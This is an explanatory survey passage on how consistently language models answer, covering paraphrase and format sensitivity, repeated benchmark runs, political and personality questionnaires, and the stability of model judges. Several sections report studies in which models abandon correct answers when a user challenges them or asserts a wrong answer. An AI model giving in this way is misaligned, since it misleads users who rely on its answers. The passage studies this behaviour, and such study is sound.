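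Faghih and colleagues found both effects in 13 models, which they ran without random sampling. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but for some models, answers to up to 23 percent of questions changed between correct and incorrect. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0 percent with the original wording and 89.7 percent on average across all wordings. If the wordings were interchangeable, the original would not have this advantage. Taking the most common result for each question raised the score to 93.6 percent, so most of the extra errors occurred on a minority of each question's wordings.

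Models often do better on a benchmark's original wording than on paraphrases of it. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and only one did better, though the models' ranking changed little. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable average shift in four models' decisions across 262 checked paraphrases. Individual decisions could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out in the average.

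Some apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of the variation to rigid scoring methods, which often mark a correct answer wrong if it uses a synonym. In an extreme example from *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), some models put more probability on "A" with a space before it than on "A" alone, which is a different token. The researcher's choice of which token to count can change the recorded answer for more than half of the questions. Scoring is a less likely explanation for GPT-4.1's mathematics results, because Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer.

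### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, combines exact repeats with changes to the question. It tests 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture.

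The variants keep the logic of the task but may change the answer, since a second picture may contain a different number of mugs. They are therefore more like parallel items in a psychological test than paraphrases, and a model can answer them differently without contradicting itself.

Each model answered each prompt six times. The measures below use c, the number of those answers that are correct, and C(c, 4), the number of ways to choose four of the correct answers.

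- pass@1 = c/6, the chance that one answer is correct.
- pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/15, the chance that at least one of four answers is correct.
- pass^4 = C(c, 4)/15, the chance that all four are correct.
- family pass@4 = 1 − the product of (1 − pass@4) over the four prompts, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct.
- family pass^4 = the product of pass^4 over the four prompts, the chance that all 16 are correct.

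A single wrong answer can sharply lower the last measure, family pass^4. Suppose a model answers each of the four prompts in a family six times and gets one answer wrong. Its average pass@1 for the family is 23/24, or 96 percent, but pass^4 for the prompt with the error is 5/15, so family pass^4 is 33 percent.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | family pass@4 | family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
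| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (lowest) | 68.7% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models score 96 to 98 percent on pass@1 but average 85.8 percent on family pass^4, mainly because small failure rates add up across four prompts. Their average pass^4 is 95.5 percent, so four unrelated prompts would all pass about 83 percent of the time. The actual figure is slightly higher because failures cluster a little within families. It is also much higher than the roughly 60 percent expected if all 16 answers were independent, because a model that solves a prompt once usually solves it every time.

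Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because family pass@4 is close to 100 percent. But one correct answer in 16 is enough to pass, so a model can pass even if it always fails one of the four prompts. On average across models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed all six times.

Some variants were also harder than others. In one family of prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined, even though reviewers had confirmed that all four had the same logic. Unequal difficulty therefore explains part of the gap between the measures.

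The benchmark includes only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so it does not estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. People solved 90.8 percent of the original prompts at the first attempt, but nobody tested whether they could give 16 correct answers in a row. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which longer reasoning did little to prevent. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision tasks.

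These measures cannot be applied directly to opinions because they count correct answers, and opinion questions have no answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times scores zero, however consistent it is. For opinions, researchers can check only whether a model's answers agree with one another. High scores on factual tasks do not show that they will, since a model may have learned the number of mugs from the picture but have nothing comparable to keep its view of immigration stable.

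### Order and format in surveys

Reversing a list of options labelled A to D changes both the position and the letter of each option. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) separated the two effects by assigning positions and letters at random. Models tended to favour the letter A more than the first position, and preferences for particular letters persisted in larger models. By contrast, a small Phi-3 model in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* consistently favoured later options. Shen and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent answers to World Values Survey questions, and that models sensitive to the order and labels of the options also tended to be sensitive to the prompt's style.

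Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the answer scale and varied whether the model replied with a number or the text of an option. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about which country's values a model resembles.

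Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The researchers then varied how they asked for the ratings.

| What changed | Measure of effect | Range over six dimensions | Dimensions with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
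| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | Weighted difference of means | 0.025–0.168 | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | Weighted difference of means | 0.015–0.770 | 3 |
| A scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | Weighted spread of means | 0.031–0.088 | 5 |
| Role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach | Weighted spread of means | 0.064–0.367 | 3 |

The largest effects come from changes that arguably alter the task. A career coach and a hiring manager may reasonably value different things in a letter, and asking for reasons gives the model more text to work from before it answers. Changing the length of the scale is more superficial and had small but mostly detectable effects. Scale design can still matter for individual items. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of how models score texts, changing the range of the scale moved 18.2 percent of texts into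 a different category.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found earlier with forced choices. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time. The four-point scale could not record indifference, so the two versions were not quite the same question. Other models also choose neutral answers when these are available. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends", and they chose one of these in 48 to 100 percent of their stated preferences.

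### A political questionnaire in three languages

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. The models answered each statement four times in English, Spanish and French. The researchers paraphrased each version by machine-translating it into German and back. This kept them from choosing convenient wordings but did not guarantee that every statement kept its meaning.

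Average answers to the original and paraphrased statements had correlations of 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model and language. But in English, the paraphrases moved four models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis. With the original wording, all five models were within 1.4 points of one another.

Both results can hold because adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change a correlation. The economic coordinate is the sum of 18 item scores divided by 8, plus a constant. If a paraphrase raised each of those scores by 0.5, the correlation between the original and new scores would be 1, but the coordinate would rise by 18 × 0.5/8, or 1.1 points. If each score instead moved by 0.5 in a random direction, the coordinate would typically change by less than 0.3. The reported correlations also cover all 62 statements, whose answers vary widely, so they stay high even when the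 answers to some economic statements change.

Paraphrasing the questionnaires also changed the estimated differences between languages. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 was 2.1 points further right on the economic axis in Spanish than in English, but with the paraphrases the difference disappeared. In French, it was still further right than in English under both wordings, by 4.8 points with the official version and 2.6 with the paraphrase. Independent translations reproduced most of the differences between languages, so errors in the official translations cannot explain all of them.

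Language also affected comparisons between models. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five changed order from English to Spanish or French, although some of these models were nearly tied. The effect may depend on the questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from voting advice websites and found very few significant differences across five Western European languages.

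### Prompt stability scores

A researcher also needs to know how much answers vary when the wording stays the same to tell whether the wording makes them unstable. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025) proposes two scores for models that sort texts into categories. The intra-prompt score is Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs of one prompt, and the inter-prompt score is the alpha across paraphrases. A high intra-prompt score with a low inter-prompt score suggests that the wording is causing the instability. If both are low, the task or the category may be poorly defined.

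Barrie and colleagues tested the effect of rewording prompts on 12 classification tasks with GPT-3.5. They first ran each original prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts. Most of the intra-prompt scores, which measure agreement between runs of the same prompt, were above 0.8, a common benchmark for good agreement. They then used a program to write paraphrases that differed more and more from the original, until some made no sense. Agreement generally fell as the paraphrases became less like the original, but on some tasks it fell quickly even while they were still close to it.

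They recommend that researchers read any paraphrase that scores below 0.8. The low score is weak evidence about the model if the paraphrase has lost the original meaning. If the meaning is intact, the classification is fragile and may not replicate. Unlike a correlation, Krippendorff's alpha falls when a paraphrase shifts every answer by the same amount. But scatter also lowers alpha, so researchers need to compare the average answer for each wording to tell the two apart.

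## Asking again within one conversation

When a question is repeated within a conversation, the model's context includes its earlier answer, so the new answer is not an independent sample. A model that answers "yes" in 70 percent of fresh conversations might always repeat its first answer when asked again, or always change it if it treats the repetition as a sign of error, and neither result would reveal the 70–30 split.

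Psychologists call the influence of a remembered answer a carryover effect, and they also find that people may do better at a task they have practised. Testers can only wait for a human subject's memory to fade, but they can delete a language model's earlier answer from the input.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and then let it answer again. The second prompt either showed the earlier answer or replaced it with "xx", and it included advice from a fictitious second model that agreed, disagreed or was blank. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials with the earlier answer hidden and 13.1 percent with it visible. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer with the earlier one visible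 but sometimes did with it hidden, so the visible trials alone would overstate its reliability.

Gemma did more than copy the earlier answer. In an easier task, where Gemma had to pick the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with a wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer in 74.5 percent of trials, but its own answer in only 8.8 percent.

Repetition can also lower agreement. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, put the same questions to eight models 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation, without commenting on the answers. When GPT-4o had to choose at random, its favourite option made up 77 percent of its answers in separate conversations but only 29 percent in a single one. The favourite's share fell from 89 to 68 percent on preference questions and from 68 to 39 percent on hard factual questions, but hardly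 changed on easy ones. Varying the answer is correct when the task is to choose at random, but on hard factual questions the model varied its answers without being given any new information.

Vo and colleagues subtract an answer's share in one conversation from its share in separate conversations. They suggest that a difference near zero on a matter of opinion may indicate a genuine preference. But if a model copied its first answer throughout each conversation, the difference would also average zero over many conversations, so the measure cannot distinguish a firm preference from copying.

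### Four kinds of follow-up

Whether a model should change its answer depends on what the user says next. Suppose its answer was that a library closes at 6 pm.

| Follow-up | Example | When a change is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral repeat | "When does the library close?" | The model finds an error by itself |
| Bare challenge | "Are you sure?" | The model rechecks and finds an error |
| Contrary opinion | "I think it closes at 8." | The user is likely enough to know better |
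| New evidence | The text of today's notice, giving 8 pm | The evidence is relevant and outweighs what the model knew |

For a contrary opinion, Bayes' rule gives a standard. If a model is 80 percent sure of one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks the other, the model's confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. If the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, confidence should fall to 0.31 and the model should switch. The calculation assumes that the adviser's errors are unrelated to the model's. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with this standard and found that, with its earlier answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. Supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. A model can therefore be stubborn when nobody objects and too easily swayed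 when somebody does.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of the answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and Tran then continued each conversation with different messages.

| Second message | Right to wrong (of 119) | Wrong to right (of 81) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 | 55.5% |
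| The answer is wrong, with no alternative | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
| A plausible wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| The correct answer | 10 | 57 | 83.0% |

The model hardly distinguished between good and bad suggestions. It adopted the correct answer in 70 percent of the cases where it had been wrong, and gave up 65 percent of its correct answers for a plausible wrong one. (Tran attributes most losses like those in the last row to the answer-matching software.) Phi-4, a larger model, was better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. When the user rejected its answer and offered another, it corrected 50 errors by adopting right suggestions and gave up only 8 correct answers for wrong ones.

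Tran also tested whether evidence could correct errors that remained after the models were asked to answer again. Each model received one sentence from a document about the question. Across four models, the top-ranked sentence corrected 90 of 111 errors when it contained the answer and 20 of 330 when it did not. Sentences without the answer also overturned up to 70 percent of a model's correct answers. A change of answer after reading a document therefore does not prove that the model weighed the evidence.

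### Counting changes in both directions

An overall flip rate combines corrections with new errors, so researchers need to count the two separately. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, r the share of those that became wrong, and w the share of wrong answers that became right. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)w − ar

For Tran's bare claim that the answer was wrong, r is 0.60 and w is 0.15, and accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. The formula also explains why challenges tend to hurt accurate models. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, and when challenged it corrects 30 percent of its errors and abandons only 5 percent of its correct answers, its accuracy still falls by 1.5 percentage points.

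The best-known early experiment on challenged answers, called the FlipFlop experiment, shows this effect. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran 67,640 conversations with ten models, seven classification tasks and five challenges. Each model answered a question, received a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and then confirmed or changed its answer. If its position was still unclear, the simulated user asked for a final answer. The researchers left out tasks on which a model did barely better than guessing, because its accuracy could have fallen only slightly.

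On average, the models changed 46 percent of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points. All ten changed wrong answers more often than right ones, which might suggest that they had some ability to detect their errors. GPT-4 changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers and 10.4 percent of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points, because about 88 percent of its initial answers were right.

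The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal. "Are you sure?" led models to change their answers in 27 percent of conversations and lowered accuracy by 8 points, compared with 57 percent and 23 points for "I don't think so, are you sure?" The second challenge also expresses an opinion, so the two do not measure exactly the same thing. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones.

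When a question has more than two possible answers, a model that changes a wrong answer may give another wrong one. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) therefore counts old errors, new errors and correct answers separately after a user asks a model to repair its answer. The GPT model kept more than 70 percent of its wrong answers to answerable questions, while another model corrected 62 to 70 percent of its own.

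Some answers would change without any challenge. If a model has a 70 percent chance of being right on every question, 30 percent of its initially correct answers would be wrong on a fresh repeat. Researchers who challenge only correct answers may mistake this variation for weakness under pressure. Comparing the results with those from a neutral follow-up helps to correct for this. In Tran's data, 12 of the 119 correct answers changed after the neutral follow-up "Again, briefly." The bare claim of error therefore accounts for about 59 of the 71 losses.

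### Arguments and social pressure

Newer models still abandon correct answers when challenged, but some do so far more often than others. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports an experiment with seven frontier models on a general knowledge test. The researchers had a model write an argument for a wrong option, then showed it to a model that had answered correctly in a new conversation. The models abandoned between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of their correct answers. Every model did so more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Because the experiment challenged only correct answers, a low rate may reflect good judgment or stubbornness. Telling these apart would require challenging wrong answers with correct arguments.

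Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the evidence contradicts them, in five models that reason about images. The questions were about clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and scenes involving stereotypes. They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly and then suggested a wrong answer in one of five ways. They stated it flatly, presented it as a belief, expressed great confidence in it, claimed authority, or said that other people agreed.

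When the suggestion came in the same prompt as the question, the models adopted the wrong answer an average of 58 percent of the time after the flat statement, the most effective kind of pressure, and 24 percent after an expression of confidence, the least effective. To check whether these differences came from the particular wording, Islam and colleagues wrote three more paraphrases of each kind of pressure and tested them on a subset of questions. The variation between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the variation between paraphrases of the same kind, with both measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a model adopts the wrong answer.

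The kind of pressure therefore mattered more than the exact wording, though the wording also mattered. With the paraphrases included, flat statements and claims of authority were still clearly stronger than the other kinds, but the order of the weaker kinds was partly uncertain. The ratio comes from single prompts and may differ for challenges later in a conversation.

Islam and colleagues also tested the same pressure as a second message, after the model had answered. Grok 4.2 Reasoning gave in 11 percent of the time instead of 37 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 40 to 51 percent, so a visible earlier answer does not make every model more resistant. Some of the measured changes may not be due to pressure, since many questions about pathology slides had yes-or-no answers and a model could have guessed correctly the first time.

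### Drift without a challenge

Answers can also shift when nobody disputes them. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that adding neutral clarifications, which changed neither the task nor the correct answer, lowered accuracy by 4.43 points across eight models.

Models that answer consistently across separate conversations can still drift within one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and completed a clinical questionnaire. For 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition, the score was identical in all 50 separate conversations. But the overall scores of four of the five models rose over nine neutral exchanges within one conversation. *Stable Personas* (2026), by contrast, reports average changes of at most 0.20 points in simulated people's self-ratings between turns 6 and 18, although observers' ratings of the same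 characters fell.

### Questionnaires given in one conversation

A model that answers a questionnaire in one conversation can be influenced by its earlier answers, even though the questions differ. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 120 personality items, either each in a fresh conversation or all in a single one. It ran each version three times and measured agreement as the percentage of items that received the same score every time. With the answer options in three different orders, GPT-4-Turbo's agreement was 45 percent for separate items and 91 percent within one conversation. Agreement was higher within one conversation in most comparisons, but when the instructions varied, GPT-4-Turbo's agreement was 53 percent for separate items and 33 percent within one conversation.

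Sandhan and colleagues then replaced all the earlier answers in the conversation with the neutral option, which the models had chosen for only two or three items. The two GPT models now chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for every item. Some of the consistency within a conversation therefore comes from models following the pattern of their earlier answers.

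When early answers influence later ones in the same conversation, internal consistency can rise while test-retest reliability falls. Suppose many models answer ten items about one trait, and each item has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 reflects real differences between the models. If all the error is independent, Cronbach's alpha is 0.71, and total scores from two administrations also correlate at 0.71. Now suppose that, because of earlier answers, 0.2 of each item's variance is error shared by all the items in a conversation. Alpha rises to 0.87 because the items agree more closely, but the correlation between two conversations falls to 0.43 because the shared error does not average out across items.

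Sandhan and colleagues kept the questions in the same order in their main comparison, so similar early answers could lead to similar later ones. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, shuffled the questions 250 times and found large shifts in some scores. They also found that keeping the conversation history could make answers more variable, especially in small models. The two results are compatible because conversation history can make answers more stable if it is the same each time, but less stable if it changes.

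Asking items together can also change the average score. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave GPT-4 a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, each in a new session. With 20 items per prompt instead of one, its scores moved towards the socially desirable end by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. GPT-4 may have been reacting to signs that it was taking a personality test, as well as or instead of copying its earlier answers. It could usually recognise such a test from five items, and telling it that a single item came from one had about the same effect as showing it five items at once.

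Removing the history of earlier questions can also change moral judgments. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose between two patients in 14 cases, 60 times each. When they removed the history of earlier cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in five of the 14 cases, GPT-4o's in one and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none.

Sandhan and colleagues argue that asking items in a shared conversation is more realistic because people use chatbots that way. As evidence, they report that role-played characters' scores were slightly closer to human ratings of those characters when the items shared a conversation. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average error fell from 6.94 to 6.45, while random answers had an error of 8.21. However, 120 answers from one conversation are still not independent measurements, and estimating their reliability requires repeating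 the whole conversation.

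## How consistently model judges repeat their own scores

A model judge receives a rubric, which lists the qualities to look for, and the material to assess. It scores a single answer in pointwise judging, while in pairwise judging it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. A program then extracts the score or verdict from the judge's reply. Developers average many scores or verdicts to rank models, use them to accept or reject answers, or train another model on them.

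According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), most pipelines ask the judge once per item and report no measure of agreement. This matters less for average scores than for individual verdicts. Yorke tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to difficult prompts with those of a baseline model. GPT-4.1 judged the same 500 pairs of answers three times at temperature 0, seeing each pair in both orders. The evaluated model's overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average the verdicts for 21.2 percent of prompts changed between win, loss and tie from one run to another. Of the 105 verdicts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so their effects on the overall score almost cancelled out.

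Even a small change in the average can alter a ranking. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring method, the model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in the three runs, because several other models scored within about two points of it. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had GPT-4o mini repeat its scoring ten times. The averages varied little compared with the full spread of models' scores, but by about as much as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking.

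Inconsistencies in a judge's verdicts don't cancel out when each verdict is acted on separately. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers labelled better and worse, and a judge can supply the labels. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) describes how companies use scores to route customers' questions or to decide whether an answer is good enough to send. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 transcribed tables three times. It gave 69 percent of the versions the same score every time, but the top-scoring version or versions were the same in all three runs for only 41 percent of the tables.

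### What each measure misses

The flip rate describes individual verdicts directly, but it is easy to misread. If a judge choosing between two verdicts gives its usual one 86 percent of the time, its flip rate is 14 percent, but two runs will disagree 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24 percent of the time. The flip rate also doesn't correct for agreement expected by chance. Its maximum is 50 percent with two possible verdicts and 67 percent with three.

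Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance but, like the ICC, is lower when the scored items differ little from one another. The ICC also doesn't show whether the error consists of many small changes or a few large ones, and some studies report it for an average instead of a single score. *Metric Match* (2026), which compares a person's ratings with a model's, reports the ICC for the average of the two. An ICC of 0.6 for single ratings corresponds to 0.75 for the average of two.

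Readers can mistake the dependability index, which is calculated for a chosen pass mark, for the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. When Zhu used pass marks of four to seven points out of ten, the judge's decisions matched the answer key 90 to 96 percent of the time, but the index was only 0.52 to 0.74. The index was no higher than 0.68 for the answer key itself, which contained no errors.

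### Early repeat studies

In 2024, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty tested judges' reliability by having three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times per question. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, McDonald's omega, a measure of reliability, ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, and two thirds of the values fell below the conventional minimum of 0.7. All three judges were less reliable on reading comprehension questions, where usually all five answers were correct, than on hard reasoning questions, where usually none was. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between good answers. When they gave the judges the correct answer and asked only whether a response matched it, omega was about 0.99.

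This contrast between tasks is more informative than the omega values. By the formula, omega is the reliability of all 100 judgments combined, so an omega of 0.6 would imply a reliability of about 0.015 for a single judgment, which is close to random choice. Omega also did not fall consistently as the temperature rose. For the Llama judge on the reasoning questions, it increased from 0.66 to 0.71, which is hard to explain if omega mainly measures sampling noise. The estimates of the 100 loadings are also likely to be imprecise because there were fewer questions than repeats.

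In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three larger open judges three times each and measured their self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. On the SummaC benchmark, a judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, it chooses between two chatbots' conversations or declares a tie. The accuracy figures below weight consistent and inconsistent summaries equally.

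| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, single run | SummaC accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for only 61 percent of the conversations. The task may partly explain this, because different people's verdicts on the same conversations had an alpha of only 0.478, but nobody measured how often one person would repeat a verdict.

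The judges also scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. DeepSeek and Qwen scored coherence and factual accuracy fairly consistently, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. If nearly all the summaries were fluent, restriction of range may explain the low alphas.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off makes a judge consistent but less accurate. The evidence for lower accuracy is weak, since the drop was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, within one standard deviation of the single-run results. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

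### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each judgment far more often. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered 29 tasks once, in ten categories including writing, coding and ethics. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1. They also scored each answer separately 50 times, from 1 to 10.

The mean flip rate was 13.6 percent, but the judges were very consistent on most pairs and very inconsistent on a few. The median rate was 4 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 6 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 11 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14. Each judge had a flip rate above 20 percent on eight questions.

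The highest flip rate, 56 percent, came from GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning task. The judge had three possible verdicts, including a tie, which was its most common verdict on this task at 44 percent. Choosing among the three at random would give a flip rate of about 67 percent. The judge's flip rate was below that, although Yagubyan describes it as worse than an even split.

Yagubyan infers from the mean that about one in seven verdicts would change in a repeat evaluation. That estimate is too low, because either run may produce the less common verdict. The flip rates for individual questions imply that two runs of each judge would disagree on at least 18 percent of verdicts. Yorke's 21.2 percent is also a rate of disagreement between runs, so the two studies' results are closer than they appear from the headline figures, even though Yorke used a larger judge at temperature 0.

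Some of the flips may come from position bias rather than sampling, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers in each trial. A judge that always chose the first answer would favour each answer about half the time, even without sampling noise. The paper also uses "A" for both GPT-4o-mini's answer and the answer shown first, but the two meanings are incompatible if the order was random. If "A" refers to position, even a judge that always preferred the same answer would have a flip rate of about 50 percent.

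*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) deliberately combines the two sources of error. Its measure of instability counts how often a judge fails to reverse its verdict when the answers swap places. This gives users a fair idea of how far to trust one verdict, but finding the cause of the instability requires running each order many times separately.

At temperature 0, with ten trials per question, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and request batching. If the order of the answers still varied between trials, position bias could also have caused them. One question had a flip rate of 50 percent, the rate a judge would average if it always picked the same position.

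Yagubyan presents the study as a stress test. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and both judges were small models from OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate was 39 percent on coding and 0 percent on ethics, while GPT-4.1-mini's was 22 and 27 percent. These differences between categories are suggestive at best, because most categories had only two or three questions. The study also reports flip rates of 2.9 percent for easy questions and 23.6 percent for hard ones, but it defined hard questions as those with high flip rates.

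Yagubyan argues that close pairs like these matter most for benchmarks, but *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that dominate measures of inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking. Random verdicts between near-equals do little harm to a ranking of models that differ widely in quality, but a developer choosing between two similar versions of a model has only close comparisons to rely on.

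### When verdicts and separate scores disagree

A judge may give two answers the same score when it rates them separately but prefer one in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a pair as inconsistent if the answer with the higher score does not win the comparison, or if two answers with equal scores do not tie.

Yagubyan found that the two answers' mean scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the judges usually chose a winner. Yagubyan interprets this as false certainty, in which a judge that has to compare two answers picks one based on a negligible difference.

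The statistical test behind this interpretation checked whether one set of answers scored higher across all 29 questions. A judge that consistently scored GPT-4o-mini's answer higher on half the questions and GPT-4o's higher on the other half could produce the same result. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. With 50 scores per answer, noise alone would make the mean scores of two answers differ by about 0.10 points on average, so at least some of the differences were probably real, though small.

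Separate scores can also be too coarse to show a preference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100, but two answers to the same prompt received identical scores 67 percent of the time. On 7,000 matched pairs, direct comparison almost always produced a winner and identified the better answer more often than separate scoring did. Some of the apparent conflict between the two methods therefore arises because separate scores miss differences between answers. However, the study cites evidence that direct comparison can amplify a judge's biases on some tasks. Repeating both methods shows how stable each is, but an independent measure of quality is needed to determine which is more accurate.

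### A latent-trait model of judges

Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exams, treats observed scores as evidence of a trait that nobody can observe directly. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to model judges. In their model, each output j has a latent quality θⱼ. If the judge uses version p of a prompt, the probability that it rates the output k or higher is

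P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which this probability is one half, and αₚ describes how sharply the ratings change with quality. The value of θⱼ is the same for every version of the prompt, so any effects of changing the prompt appear in α and β.

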